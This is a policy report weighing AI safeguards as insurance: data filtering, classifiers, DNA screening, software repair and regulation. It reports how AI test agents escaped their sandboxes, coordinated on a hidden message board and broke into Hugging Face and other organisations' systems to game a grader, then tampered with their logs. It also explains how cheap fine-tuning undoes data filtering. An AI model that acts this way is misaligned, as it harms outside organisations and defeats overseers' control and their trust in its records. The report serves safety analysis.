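Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. The second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. That share should be smaller for a larger model, because training it on the same documents takes more computation but filtering them does not.

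The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. On questions about weapons-related biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

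Other tests support the idea, with some caveats. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed words and parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest models, learning medicine took 7,000 times as much computation with filtering.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Anthropic in which filtering reduced a model's score on questions about CBRN weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the researchers count this as a one-third reduction in the margin above guessing. But the unfiltered model did not do much better than guessing, so the test shows little about how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well. The classifier that scored best on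 artificial documents also did poorly on real ones. When the researchers added it to their filter as a second check, the trained model's weapons score rose slightly.

The main doubt is whether the protection lasts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, but even in the largest, fine-tuning restored the lost performance for $47 to $79. Filtering greatly weakened predictions about mutations in retroviruses but barely changed those for the family that includes influenza.

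Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that an attacker able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and point out that the test questions and documents they used cost another team more than $200,000 to make. This defence is reasonable for general language models but weaker for protein models, because the missing sequences came from a database that researchers share openly.

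If nobody ever used a model to make a biological weapon, the filter would have made the model less useful to legitimate biologists with no benefit in return. A protein model that performs badly on viruses is a poor tool for designing vaccines. The loss need not be permanent, though, because the weakness that lets an attacker easily reverse the filter would let the developer reverse it too.

The filtering software would still have some use if the hazard never appeared. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it reused existing CBRN filtering for its open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shared filters for weapons-related content and child sexual abuse material. Filtering may not work for every hazard, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text didn't reliably produce models that resist being made toxic,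 and suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. If they are right, removing papers on how an AI could deceive people, as Chen and colleagues suggest, might do little to keep an agent within its authority.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that would avoid discarding the knowledge by putting dangerous subjects in separate modules that a developer can switch off. Anthropic explains that training on text about virology, for example, updates only the virology module. The developer could then remove that module from the public version and keep it for vetted scientists, or restore it for everyone if the hazard never appeared. This is an option-preserving safeguard, but a thief who stole the complete model would get the module as well.

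### A classifier for nuclear weapons

Anthropic's nuclear classifier flags conversations that might help someone develop a nuclear weapon and is supposed to ignore those about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The people best able to tell these conversations apart work for the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and can't share much of what they know.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency began testing Claude in April 2024, which Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. After a year of tests, the agency gave Anthropic a shareable list of warning signs. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tried it on artificial conversations, and the agency checked the results. This way, the agency didn't have to reveal its secrets and Anthropic didn't have to hand over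 its customers' conversations.

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of test prompts at just over 300. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, roughly 80, were harmless. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, a test with 80 harmless prompts would still have a nearly even chance of producing no false alarms.

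The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of the company's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless.

If no model ever became useful for making nuclear weapons, the list of warning signs would have almost no use. Anthropic would still have a working relationship with the agency and a method of testing a classifier without exchanging secrets, which it thinks others could use in different areas of national security. The company also planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing reduces what each developer has to spend, but it doesn't make the classifier more useful if the hazard never appears.

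### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can screen each order by checking for dangerous sequences and confirming that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A model might help someone plan a biological attack, but that person may still need to buy DNA. Screening works the same way whether the plan came from a model, a textbook or the customer's own training, so it applies only to biological threats, including those that don't involve AI.

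Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how screening in the United States has moved from voluntary industry practice towards government requirements. Both main parties support it on national security grounds, and the industry also favours binding rules. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the current policy applies only to federally funded science, and that only Congress can extend it to everyone else.

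Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 that would require every provider of synthetic genes to screen its orders and customers. In August IFP was still urging Congress to pass such a requirement, so the lead time here depends much more on legislators than on technology.

Incomplete coverage is a serious weakness, because a customer with bad intentions can look for a provider that doesn't screen. Hopkins thinks American rules could reduce this problem abroad. If foreign companies had to screen orders before they could sell in the United States, many might start screening without an international treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

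Screening DNA orders is therefore a better investment than a nuclear classifier for a government that doubts AI will ever help with weapons. But it still isn't no-regret, because if nobody tried to misuse synthetic DNA, with or without AI, providers would have checked orders and researchers would have waited for their orders without any benefit.

### Repairing software before attackers have capable models

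Software repair is more certain to be useful even without AI, because criminals already exploit software flaws every day. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to a powerful model to help with this repair. IFP proposes a larger, three-year national programme, "Operation Patchlight", in which AI companies, software maintainers and critical infrastructure operators would find and repair flaws in open-source code.

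A second proposal, "The Great Refactor", would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common errors in how programs use memory. Translation can remove a whole class of flaws, including ones nobody has found, instead of fixing them one at a time. IFP thinks this could save billions of dollars in cybersecurity costs. The project would be no-regret if the savings exceeded the cost of translating and testing the code.

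Neither programme could finish before the danger IFP expects. In August 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to use a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months. It also estimated that AI's cyber abilities double about every five months, so they would double about seven times during a three-year programme. Defenders would have to repair the most important software first and accept that attackers might reach the rest before they do.

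A repair lasts as long as people use the repaired program, although programmers will add new flaws when they change it. A repair effort that comes too late for the first attacks can therefore still prevent later ones. A classifier, by contrast, protects people only while the developer keeps it running.

### Labelling AI-generated media

Before the 2024 elections, governments and technology companies worried that realistic fake recordings of candidates would mislead voters. One response was to label AI-generated media with a hidden watermark or attached data about its origin. Someone who wants to deceive voters can use a tool that adds no label, so labels mostly help people recognise fakes made with tools from companies that cooperate.

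Researchers can't tell whether the preparation was worthwhile just by counting the deceptive fakes that circulated. A low count could mean that few people tried, that the labels deterred them, or that the best fakes went unnoticed. Even a large number of fakes might have changed few votes. To judge the labels, researchers would also need to know how people responded to labelled and unlabelled fakes.

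The labels have uses outside elections. Jackson lists extortion and theft among the crimes that people can commit with fake photographs and videos. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends watermarks and standards for attached data as protections against sexual images of children. It says the main obstacle is getting companies to agree on a standard and adopt it. A standard that companies adopted for an election would therefore keep much of its value afterwards. The work staff did during the campaign to find fakes of particular candidates would be less useful after the election.

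### Should governments protect society or restrict models?

DNA screening and software repair both make society better able to withstand an attack, no matter who carries it out. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments should invest heavily in such measures instead of relying on restrictions on AI companies.

The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Enforcement was possible partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the basic techniques are well known and other countries can match the leading models within months. The essay argues that if restrictions can delay the spread of AI by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for when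 everyone has the same abilities.

The essay also objects to the restrictions themselves. By its definition, a measure is more "extraordinary" the more it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. Controlling dangerous models effectively would require limits on open-weight models and perhaps government licences for new releases, and the next powerful technology would then create pressure for similar controls. The essay does accept that voluntary tests before a model's release could help if they gave defenders more time.

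The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is different because its abilities can emerge without even its developers expecting them. He fears AI may quickly become dangerous in many new areas, and thinks this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. His argument also exposes a difficulty for resilience, because a government can't prepare for an unforeseen danger as specifically as it can repair software that it knows attackers exploit.

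IFP supports investment in resilience, but its account of biology gives another reason not to rely on resilience alone. Better models may help biological attackers sooner than defenders. Attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply quickly, whereas defenders need factories, equipment and medicines, which AI can't supply nearly as fast.

Resilience can also make restrictions less necessary. IFP argues that the US government would not have needed to restrict Claude Mythos if computer systems had been highly secure and defenders could have repaired new flaws quickly. A government that dislikes controls on AI therefore has a particular reason to pay for repairs.

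According to the essay, governments neglect resilience because federal policymaking is slow and officials find it easier to justify intervening in a few AI companies than in society at large. The long wait for a screening law fits this explanation. A restriction that a government can impose next month may be better than a resilience programme that it will never fund.

### Wasted money and unclaimed insurance

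Like the fire insurance mentioned earlier, a safeguard isn't a waste of money just because its hazard never appears. But developers and officials could use this argument to excuse almost any purchase. To count as insurance, the safeguard must have covered a danger that was plausible when they paid for it, and must have been able to prevent enough harm to justify the price.

IFP acknowledges that experts disagree about whether AI will help novices make biological weapons, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. Models have kept improving on every biology test since then. A developer that filtered its training data in 2025 was therefore guarding against a real possibility, even if no attack ever follows.

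Filtering an open-weight model provides little protection against a skilled attacker who has the right data and $100, but it may still stop someone who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model. If developers were worried mainly about the skilled attacker, filtering was a poor safeguard whether or not the attack came.

A safeguard can also be worth its cost at first and become wasteful later. A developer pays for a classifier's computation and reviewers every year, so it should reconsider the expense if new evidence makes the hazard less likely. If the developer records its reasons for adopting the safeguard at the start, managers can later check whether those reasons still hold. Otherwise they may keep paying for it indefinitely and count each year without an incident as a success.

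### Keeping a small version ready

A planner can also do the slowest preparatory work now, such as collecting a classifier's test cases and signing contracts with experts, and build the rest only if the hazard appears.

Suppose, as in the worked example, that there is a 90% chance that one of six possible hazards appears, its harm would spread evenly over two years, and each safeguard costs 12 and takes eighteen months to build. A planner who waits without preparing nets less than 1. If spending 1 on preparation for each hazard reduces the lead time to six months, the planner nets about 17 after paying for all the preparation, whereas building all six safeguards in advance loses 27. If no hazard appears, the planner loses 6 by preparing, compared with 72 by building every safeguard.

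The result in this invented example depends heavily on how much time the preparation saves. If it cut the lead time only to fifteen months, the planner would gain almost nothing. The money should therefore go to whatever would otherwise cause the longest delay.

The nuclear classifier took a year of secret testing and working out how to share the results. A government could make similar arrangements with developers for other kinds of weapon without paying for finished classifiers. For DNA screening, the delay is mostly political. NTI points out that the text of the necessary law already exists, but it doesn't help much if Congress won't vote on it.

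IFP applies the same idea to medical manufacturing. It wants Congress to fund "warm-base" factories, which stay ready to produce treatments for a new disease at short notice. They cost more than a written plan, but a government with only a plan couldn't train a workforce and get machines working within a month.

Training-data filtering is harder to keep in reserve, because a developer can't apply it to an already trained model. The developer can prepare the filter and test questions for the next model, but the current one will retain what it learned from unfiltered data. Switchable modules would solve this problem only if the developer included them from the start.

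Small versions of these safeguards also deteriorate. Test cases go out of date as models change, experts move to other jobs, and a contract is of little use if nobody remembers how to activate it. Regular exercises would reveal some of these failures, but they add to the cost each year. Partial preparation makes most sense for a safeguard like the nuclear classifier, which has few other uses and whose slowest work can be done in advance. It makes much less sense to only plan software repairs, since a plan won't remove any flaws and the repairs are useful even if the AI attacks never happen.

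## Which hazards arrived by 2026, and which safeguards helped?

By late 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of several outside organisations during tests run by AI companies. The companies had switched off many of the safeguards they apply to customers. Stored records and response teams helped more than weight security or staged access, though mostly after the damage was done. For biology and persuasion, the best evidence was about what models could do, not about severe harm they had caused.

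### Expected and actual hazards

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. Anthropic's first framework dealt mainly with catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and with models that could act and copy themselves without human intervention. OpenAI's, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

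The early hazard lists were fairly good. The table separates thresholds from actual harm because a developer can treat a threshold as reached long before anyone is harmed.

| Hazard | What OpenAI decided | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Applied "High" safeguards as a precaution from July 2025 | A trial with novices found no significant effect on its main outcome |
| Cyberattack | "High" as a precaution in February 2026, "Critical" in September 2026 | Developers' own agents broke into real organisations |
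| Persuasion | Stopped tracking it in April 2025 | Strong experimental results in June 2026 |
| Autonomy | Tracked only self-improvement by December 2025 | Agents exceeded their authority; studies of self-replication conflict |

In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well as before release. The timing mattered in July 2026 because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

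In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the most direct test of the biological hazard, a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on the main outcome. This is some evidence against the fear behind OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns people with only basic training. But a trial of this size can miss a dangerous improvement. If one novice in twenty would succeed without a model, and the two groups were equal in size, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about one in five and would probably miss a rise to one in ten. The models tested were also more than a year old by late 2026.

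OpenAI's decision on biology was therefore a precaution, and later evidence hasn't shown whether it was needed. In September 2026, Anthropic discovered that some customers had used Claude in ways that could support weapons work, but that doesn't show that anyone built a weapon.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories in April 2025, although Google DeepMind and Nvidia still covered manipulation when METR compared AI companies' safety policies that December. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

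An experiment like this shows that an ability exists, but doesn't show that anyone has used it to manipulate an election. Earlier evidence was also thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for dangerous persuasion "weakly plausible". The rating describes how good the evidence is, not how likely the danger is. They gave loss of control as a whole the same rating, and found only two studies of self-replication, whose results conflicted.

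After OpenAI dropped the category, it could still ban manipulative campaigns and investigate accounts, but it gave up a threshold that would require stronger safeguards if tests went badly. Keeping the tests would probably have taken little effort compared with building a safeguard, and Uuk and colleagues point out that tests of persuasion and self-replication are useful for both misuse and loss of control. A developer unsure whether a hazard will appear has good reason to keep measuring it even if it stops building a safeguard specific to that hazard.

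### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards it applies to customers. It put them in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents escaped their isolation by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They reached the internet through it and found login credentials already exposed there. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

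Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway to help the group find a way to cheat on the test.

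The two accounts differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the answers but believed the scorer would reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

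Many of the agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing those tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to give up might have prevented much of the activity with little effort, though this is an inference. Such a fix would also be narrow, because it would do nothing about an agent that someone had deliberately told to attack.

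### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had noticed something wrong well before July 11:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
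- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was.

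Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Although the July attack went undetected, detection had worked at least three times. On 27 June the responders had an alert, knew which test had caused it, and had the authority to recommend stopping, but no rule made stopping the default. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. Paged staff should now pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would probably have stopped the June test, because the alert was genuine. It might not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI could have restarted the test after an incomplete repair, as it did on 7 July.

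A pause rule is a general safeguard in the sense that responders can use it without knowing which hazard they face. But every alert they can't quickly explain interrupts research, so whether the rule is low-regret depends on how many such alerts there are. OpenAI hasn't published that number.

### Which safeguards would have made a difference?

It is a fairly safe inference that neither weight security nor staged access would have prevented the attack, because the agents were already running inside OpenAI. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model family involved, which made it harder for anyone to run the models again but came too late to protect Hugging Face.

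The stricter network isolation that goes with high levels of weight security would probably have helped. OpenAI has since added independent layers of protection so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system.

Staged access may look less useful in 2026 than it will later. Leicht observes that the visible dangers have so far come from some of the most safety-conscious organisations, because they have the most powerful models first. He expects this to change as less careful developers and people with bad intentions get similar models. Staged access does nothing about incidents from the organisations that have the models first, but it could delay incidents from those that get them later.

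User monitoring didn't apply because there was no user, though some of the same technology might have worked. OpenAI makes four claims about it:

- The filters on its public services would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it tested.
- The instructions and software that surround its public models can reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.
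- Its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

These claims are plausible, but they come from OpenAI itself, which made them knowing what the attack looked like and calls some of the experiments preliminary. Wijk and colleagues didn't check them because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope of their investigation. The last claim also assumes that someone would have acted on an alert, but no one acted on the alert of 27 June.

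A developer can't measure a model's full hacking ability while blocking its attempts to hack, but it can still watch the model and intervene if it leaves the test. OpenAI already monitored agents, but had concentrated on its staff's programming rather than on research and testing. Extending that monitoring earlier would have applied an existing safeguard to a hazard already present at OpenAI. The delay seems to have happened because OpenAI expected trouble elsewhere, not because it needed time to invent a new safeguard.

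Stored records were essential for reconstructing the attack, though the agents had tampered with some of them. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts. These alterations were small tests, and the steps the agents took to set them up remained visible, but the researchers couldn't rule out alterations they had missed. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different attempts or different records. Either way, a developer should keep its main record somewhere an agent can't change it. This precaution matters less for ordinary customers typing questions.

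### The defenders' problem

Hugging Face's own response team detected the intrusion and cut the agents off. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI to pick out the important alerts, then closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. AI also helped the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. At the time, the company didn't know whose agents they were.

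Hugging Face's team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers.

So misuse monitoring did nothing to prevent this attack and hindered the response to it. Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency. A trusted-access programme could solve the same problem if the developer had approved the company in advance, though the company would have to send attack data and stolen credentials to an outside provider. Either preparation also helps against ordinary hackers, so it is a plausible low-regret investment for companies likely to be attacked.

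### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 stored runs of its own hacking tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, beginning in April.

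Unlike OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's didn't have to break out. They already had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, although they had been told they had none. They mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. A newer research model stopped once it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into the difference, because the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

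The two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Without the stored runs, these incidents might never have been discovered. But the earliest records had gone unexamined for about three months, so keeping logs and reading them should count as separate safeguards. Anthropic thinks checking the network connections beforehand and reviewing the logs as the tests ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but nobody outside the company had verified this when it published the account.

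Another company's incident report finally prompted Anthropic to investigate. Hugging Face's earlier disclosure had likewise helped OpenAI connect its own security alert to the attack. The experts in the 2024 survey expected incident reporting to work against more kinds of risk than most other measures. These two cases support that expectation, at least for discovering that something has gone wrong, though neither report prevented the incident it described.

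### Incidents after July

More reports followed the July cases. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model entering someone else's systems without permission (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Incidents under investigation may turn out to be trivial, so the number is weak evidence of how many outside systems the agents entered.

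California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that he alleges OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says all large developers face such risks.

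If the allegation is right, the public record is a poor basis for judging safeguards, because outsiders have seen only about a third of the cases. The unseen ones could include times when safeguards worked well, and failures that OpenAI preferred not to publicise.

Bonta alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. By his account, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. In July, eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests. On this evidence, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem but still wasn't meeting its own 30-minute standard for stopping one.

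Independent researchers may soon be able to check more of this. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has started a pilot that gives four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

The table below shows whether each safeguard helped against each of the main hazards. "Unknown" means there is no good evidence either way. It is the most common result because a prevented attack usually leaves nothing to count.

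| Hazard | Weight security | User monitoring | Staged access | Logging | Response teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Unknown | Anthropic found and banned suspicious accounts; harm prevented unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Customers' cyberattacks | Unknown | Caught most harmful requests in OpenAI's tests; attacks prevented unknown | Gave defenders time to repair flaws; attacks prevented unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
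| Large-scale persuasion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Would not have prevented the attack (inference) | Not applied; OpenAI says similar tools would have flagged it, unverified | Did not prevent it | Made reconstruction possible, despite some tampering | OpenAI's let the tests continue after early alerts; Hugging Face's cut the agents off |
| Anthropic's agents, April to July 2026 | Would not have prevented the incidents (inference) | Not applied; Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked them, unverified | Would not have prevented them (inference) | Revealed them, the earliest after about three months | Stopped all hacking tests on the day the review began |

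## Which obligations should regulators impose before the hazard is known?

Regulators have the strongest case for acting early when a safeguard works against several hazards and takes a long time to build. If it works against only one hazard and is quick to build, they can usually wait until tests show that a model has the dangerous ability. Existing AI laws don't base duties on these two factors. Most require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but let each developer decide how much protection to provide.

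### What the laws already require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets developers' duties by training compute and revenue, regardless of what their models can do. It covers any developer that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

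Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. It also must not punish the employees who manage these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger. Larger developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights, use outside assessors and respond to incidents. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models.

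These duties apply before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, but the law still names hazards. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by one of three routes:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
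- evading the control of its developer or user

Large-scale political persuasion is not on the list. Neither, apparently, is a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model.

SB 53 defines a reportable incident more narrowly still. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovered that a spy had copied its most dangerous model might not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused no disclosed injuries, so it would probably have been reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The 76 experts in the 2024 survey had in mind a broader duty that included near misses and security threats, so their confidence in incident reporting doesn't fully extend to SB 53.

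The European Union's threshold for training computation is a tenth of California's. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers can show that they comply by following the 2025 code of practice, which lists four risks to assess: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

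*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the code requires much more detail than American state laws do. A developer has to describe its approach to risk in one document and show in another how each model complies, and some of this material goes to the European AI Office. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish the kind of safety protocol that many already wrote voluntarily. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of how to implement SB 53, adds that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315).

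Two bills in Congress would go further. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that large developers would have to publish a framework covering weight security, incident response and thresholds for catastrophic risk. The very largest would also have to hire government-licensed auditors. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes an earlier draft that required audits twice a year at companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

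The other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would test how likely a system is to cause an incident.

| Law or bill | Who must comply | Duties whatever the hazard | Duties tied to a hazard or capability |
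|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2025 code | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Security, incident reports, a written framework | Assessing four named risks and reducing those that are too high |
| California SB 53 (New York and Illinois are similar) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A published framework, a security plan, whistleblower protection | Assessing and reporting harm by three named routes |
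| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger ones | A published framework, weight security, incident reports, audits for the largest | Thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developers above a compute threshold | Government testing before sale | Depends on what the tests look for |

Whether developers must comply depends on how much computation they use and how much revenue they earn. What they must look for depends mostly on the named hazards. The state laws largely let developers decide which test results should lead to stronger protection.

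### How SB 53 works in practice

Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The law is meant to give later lawmakers better evidence without committing them to rules that may soon be outdated.

Verification is the weaker part so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that officials have no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stricter rules, but Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its testing and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

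A developer can also comply without changing much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate policy. He worries that any company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company required to publish a framework.

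Starting in January 2027, officials must give the legislature annual anonymised reports on the incidents and whistleblower disclosures they have reviewed. These should help show whether SB 53 reveals problems that companies would otherwise have kept quiet. They will be less useful for judging weight security, because a theft that has not yet hurt anyone needn't appear in them.

### Sorting duties by scope and lead time

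The table below gives a rule for deciding which duties to impose early. The rule is an inference from the earlier evidence on lead times and reuse, and no legislature has adopted it.

| | Long lead time | Short lead time |
|---|---|---|
| General safeguard | Impose a duty early | Write a plan and practise it |
| Hazard-specific safeguard | Prepare the slowest parts, or fund them publicly | Wait for evidence of the capability |

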